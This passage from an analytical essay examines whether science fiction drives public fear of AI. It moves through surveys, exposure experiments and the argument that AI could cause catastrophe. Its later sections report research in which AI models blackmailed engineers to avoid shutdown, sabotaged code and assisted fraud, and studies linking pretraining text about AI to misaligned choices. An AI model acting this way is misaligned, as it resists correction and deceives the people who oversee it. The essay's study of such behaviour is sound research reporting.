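| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% |

France has its own storytelling tradition, to which *Imagining AI* devotes a chapter, yet the French were as worried as the Australians. Nigerians took the survey in English and were among the least worried. A country's level of development predicts these answers better than its language does. The online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria over-represent city dwellers, though, and respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers that please the questioner. South Korea does not fit a simple pattern of rich and poor countries. Kelley and colleagues connected its results with everyday exposure to technology, such as home automation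 and the world's highest density of robots.

Later polling also counts against the idea that fear of AI is specifically Anglophone. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* found that roughly half of adults in Italy, Brazil and Greece, as well as in the United States and Australia, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In South Korea the figure was 16%, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of Hollywood films if they reach everyone. *The Terminator* could have contributed to concern in Italy and Brazil, but Japanese and South Korean audiences have seen it too.

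Opinion also changes faster than storytelling traditions do. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that opinion shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and has changed little since. Some countries kept shifting. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stories might still set the starting level of opinion, but the technology and the news about it better explain the changes.

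### Surveys and experiments on exposure to fiction

Surveys of individuals avoid some of the problems of comparing countries. The clearest link comes from a 2017 paper by Liang and Lee, which used a random sample of 1,541 Americans. Pintér reports that people who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. This does not show that science fiction caused the fear, because fearful people may seek out such films.

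In another national American survey, Brewer and colleagues (2022) found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, while fans who often talked about technology with other people were less so. The effect of science fiction may depend on what else people read and hear, in which case opposite effects could cancel out in an average across all viewers. Or science fiction may have no effect, and the fans in each group may differ in other ways.

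Young and Carpenter (2018) came closer to an experiment on fiction in their study of autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots". They had the polling company YouGov survey a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in 2013, and tested whether the framing of the question, or a prompt to think about science fiction, changed people's views of the weapons. Pintér reports that neither had a significant effect. But heavy consumers of science fiction were much more opposed to the weapons, especially when they had been thinking about the genre beforehand. Viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were also more likely to object than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

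The researchers could vary the questions but not which films people had seen in the previous thirty years, so the link with viewing habits is only a correlation. The link was stronger after a prompt, which suggests that fiction may supply ideas that affect a judgement only when something brings them to mind. If so, headlines that put a Terminator beside a story about AI could matter more than the films.

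Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested something close to those headlines. In a representative online survey, they used text and pictures, including film images, to present AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. According to Pintér, the framing affected support for both developing and banning AI. This is the best evidence here that material from fiction can change attitudes, at least during a survey. But a captioned film still is more like an advertisement than a two-hour story, in which the audience may come to like the robot. Pintér reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so it could be too small to matter outside the survey.

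Kumar and Rukmini (2024) did use whole films. Their 128 engineering students watched science fiction, read an article about humans and robots, and then answered questions. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, and 77.3% expected mechanisation to transform the world by 2030. Pintér points out that the study does not show what the students thought beforehand. Without that, or a comparison with students who saw something else, the figures could reflect opinions the students already held. The article may also have influenced them as much as the films did.

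### The untested links

A film can affect a law or a product in the way the Cambridge researchers describe only if people see it, take an expectation from it, keep that expectation and act on it. People clearly do see these films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several well-known AI films. Bingaman's experiment suggests that fictional images can briefly change people's opinions, but the effect of a complete story is much less certain.

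Little is known about whether the expectation lasts. Pintér found few experiments in the research up to 2025 and no studies that followed people over a long period. Experience may displace fiction. When Bruckenberger and colleagues (2013) let people meet a real robot in the street, they adjusted their earlier hopes and fears to what they saw. Most of the studies on exposure date from before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used an AI system. Fiction may have less influence now that more people have direct experience of AI, unless films now shape how people interpret the systems they use.

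There is even less evidence that changes in opinion lead to action. Someone who tells a pollster that they oppose autonomous weapons may not vote on the issue, and none of these studies tracked whether a change of mind led to a purchase, a research grant or a regulation. Researchers could run a stronger test by randomly assigning people to watch a frightening film about AI, a hopeful one or an unrelated one, and questioning them before the viewing and again months later. They could also record what people did, such as whether they signed a petition or accepted an AI tool at work.

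## Whether fear of AI catastrophe comes from science fiction

People could still be right to fear AI even if that experiment showed that frightening films make them more afraid of it. This matters most for catastrophe concern, the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics replied that this fear came from science fiction.

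### The case that the fear is inherited

Heffernan (2023) gives the most detailed version of this criticism in *Orga is not Mecha*. She traces the fear to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, mathematicians who worked together at Bletchley Park. In 1951 Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a society destroys almost three centuries of inventions because it fears that machines will evolve and take over. Butler later explained that he had been playing with a false analogy between machines and living things, so in Heffernan's view Turing took a satire literally. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He added that it is "sometimes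 worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

Heffernan argues that later enthusiasts kept citing fiction in place of evidence, and that money from technology billionaires gave their ideas academic standing. Her psychological explanation is that people in an industry that damages society and the environment fear rogue machines because they cannot face their own responsibility.

Dihal reached a related conclusion from the stories themselves. She reads the uprising as a retelling of slavery and, in a passage that Henrickson quotes, calls it "certainly not about the current state of the technology". The 2018 Royal Society report warned of "false fears" and noted that many British news outlets illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories came from science fiction authors'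 imaginations. One said the thought experiments in Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's books are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this does not make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk.

Turing and Good knew the fiction, but the historical evidence does not show that they got the idea from it. Turing gave his own reasons: the machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He mentioned Butler only at the end, as an illustration. Good found it "curious" that people so seldom raised the problem of control outside science fiction. His remark reads more like a complaint about his colleagues than an appeal to novels as proof.

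The science fiction writer Ted Chiang linked the fear of AI catastrophe to Silicon Valley. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that the fear came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took an interest later.

Cave and Dihal's own position on extinction is less clear. In "Scary Robots", Cave and colleagues cited evidence that communication about AI was going wrong, and quoted the Lords committee's view that many hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality". That judgement does not single out extinction. The 2018 report is similarly vague, giving "implausible AI and humanoid robotics" as its example of a false fear.

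The 2018 report also quotes a well-known warning about AI, a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history". The team used the quotation as an example of grand hopes and left out the next sentence, where the scientists warned that creating AI might also be the last such event unless people learned to avoid the risks.

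### Whether the argument survives without the stories

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Someone may first learn from a disaster film that an asteroid could hit the Earth. The film is poor evidence, but the belief is true, and astronomers have much better evidence for it. Where a belief came from does matter if a person has no other reason to hold it. Someone who realises they fear AI only because of *The Terminator* should become less confident, but someone who has studied the arguments need not.

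People's motives don't show whether they are right about AI catastrophe, and neither do the origins of their beliefs. Heffernan suggests that guilt might explain why some people in the industry fear rogue machines. But companies that sell AI also have a reason to play down its dangers, just as tobacco companies encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer.

Heffernan's criticism is more than a genetic fallacy because she also claims that fiction "often stands in place of any proof". If people had no other grounds for fearing AI catastrophe, the fear would have no basis once they stopped treating the stories as evidence.

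The argument for fearing AI catastrophe can be made without fiction. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it towards a goal that only approximates their wishes. A capable system may then meet that goal in a way they never intended, like Recchia's pancake-hurling machine. This does little harm while someone can switch the machine off. But almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gains resources and stops people from changing the goal. A far more capable system might therefore resist correction without hating anyone.

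An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares humanity to ants on a building site, which workers kill in large numbers only because the ants are in the way. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than humans, could act through any electronic device within reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites, so it would not need a Terminator's body.

This argument doesn't depend on a robot, a slave or a rebellion. If Recchia is right that films miss the ways real systems fail, they leave out the argument's central step. He was not endorsing concern about catastrophe, since he also wrote that popular films inflate "implausible fears". The argument has weaknesses, but people can debate them without mentioning films. Trained systems may not pursue goals so consistently, developers may notice the problem in time, and intelligence may not bring as much power as the comparison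 with ants implies.

Some of the people most worried about AI also distrust fiction as a guide to it. Yudkowsky complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time he raised the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A forecaster can assign probabilities to many possible futures or admit to not knowing, while a storyteller has to choose one future and fill in the details. Someone who asks whether machines will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one specific future out of a vast number without evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought that viewers reason from such films as if the events had happened on another planet, even though they don't take them as prophecy.

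Yudkowsky also quoted Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch, although this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over robot warriors. If so, films might make people too optimistic by leading them to expect a war that humans can win. But Yudkowsky admitted that, in a discussion of real AI, he had defended a point by arguing about the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, before remembering that the character didn't exist. This gives some support to Heffernan's view of how fiction enters these discussions, but it doesn't affect the argument about goals.

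### Fiction as metaphor

*Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) argues that science fiction is not a forecast. Writers give machines feelings and a will of their own because drama needs characters, and the machines often stand for something else. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can represent organisations that can't admit their flaws, and Skynet can represent dictatorship. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024) discusses the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*, which replaced the human world government of Aldous Huxley's novel with an AI. Hermann takes this as a sign that AI has become a metaphor for unaccountable power.

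Hermann also criticises research on AI narratives, which she thinks treats the stories as "a serious representation of the potential of real AI". This is only partly fair to the Cambridge team. Dihal also reads the uprising as about something other than technology, and the 2018 report criticised the stories as unrealistic. The criticism applies better to the four pairs, which classify stories by what people hope or fear from machines. Heffernan objects to the pairs on similar grounds, arguing that Cave and Dihal lost the historical differences between their 300 works by grouping them so broadly and by combining fiction with non-fiction.

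If Skynet is about dictatorship, *The Terminator* is not evidence for or against an AI catastrophe. Hermann nevertheless concludes that the real risks lie in governments and companies using AI to score, exploit and watch people, not in humanoid robots or conscious machines. But the argument about badly specified goals does not depend on either. She is more cautious about the 2023 statement on extinction, writing that people still debate whether such warnings are more than marketing and a distraction.

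In their book *Storylistening* (2021), Dillon and Craig, two of the project's original members, argue that stories can inform public decisions alongside other kinds of evidence. For example, officials could read Forster's *The Machine Stops* and ask what would happen if a system everyone relied on failed, without treating the story as a prediction.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

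A common worry is that fear of AI catastrophe distracts from present problems. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for discussion of actual risks instead. The 2018 report had also warned that false fears could overshadow existing problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be, although not every experiment used all three measures.

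The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that they distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11, which could be due to chance. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

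This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But although an individual can easily worry about both, a minister who spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. The experiments do not show how governments, funders or newspapers divide their attention, or what effect years of coverage would have.

Fear of extinction may not compete strongly for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Extreme fear can still be useful, and the 2018 report itself credited it with helping to make nuclear power safer.

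### What AI systems have done

The 2018 report said that human-like AI "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still differ from humans in many ways, but the idea that human-like AI is far off is a much weaker reason to dismiss fears of catastrophe than it seemed in 2018.

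There is also evidence about how such systems behave. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests that placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further types of failure in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

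Some of the evidence comes from real use of AI systems rather than invented scenarios. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Anthropic observed while testing Claude and using it internally.

These results support one premise of the argument for worrying about AI catastrophe, that training can produce systems that act against their developers' wishes. They do not show that such systems will become powerful enough to overcome human control. Anthropic writes that models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, but that its checks cannot rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action.

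An AI that blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down is more like Skynet than Recchia's pancake machine. Anthropic's researchers now suspect that this behavior did, in a sense, come from fiction.

### Stories as training data

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. The collection includes science fiction and arguments about AI, so a model playing the part of an AI may draw on how AIs behave in those texts.

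In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical version of Anthropic's article, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this idea to explain the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which did not prepare the model to act as an agent. They think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and followed its expectations of how an AI in such a story behaves, which it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

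The researchers then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, none of them about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. With a larger collection that also included documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%. This shows that such texts can change a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples might help whatever the cause was. A more direct test would compare models trained with and without the texts suspected of causing it.

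Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model, varying only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents about AIs, behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers would want. The added documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

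| What the model read | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The drop after filtering is the best evidence that human writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed non-fiction as well as stories about villains such as HAL, and the added documents ranged from research papers to film plots. The study therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from fiction. Safety researchers' own papers about deceptive AI may contribute too.

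The harmful effect was also less robust than the helpful one. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference on questions the documents did not cover. After all the models had received the same assistant training, the one trained on these documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues found that some other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When the trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose misaligned actions 9% of the time if their training had included the good examples and 34% if it had not. But these models were far less capable than the leading ones, and picking one of two answers is much easier than acting well over a long task.

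If stories do influence models in this way, the blackmail tests are weaker evidence for the argument about goals, because a model may be copying a fictional villain rather than resisting shutdown in order to achieve something. A model with real power could still do as much damage by copying a villain as by pursuing a goal. Fiction could therefore add to the danger even if nobody who watched the films believed them.

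The documents about well-behaved AIs worked much better than the filter, so removing the frightening stories may not be the best remedy. Many of those documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without examples of such choices may not learn what makes the action harmful.
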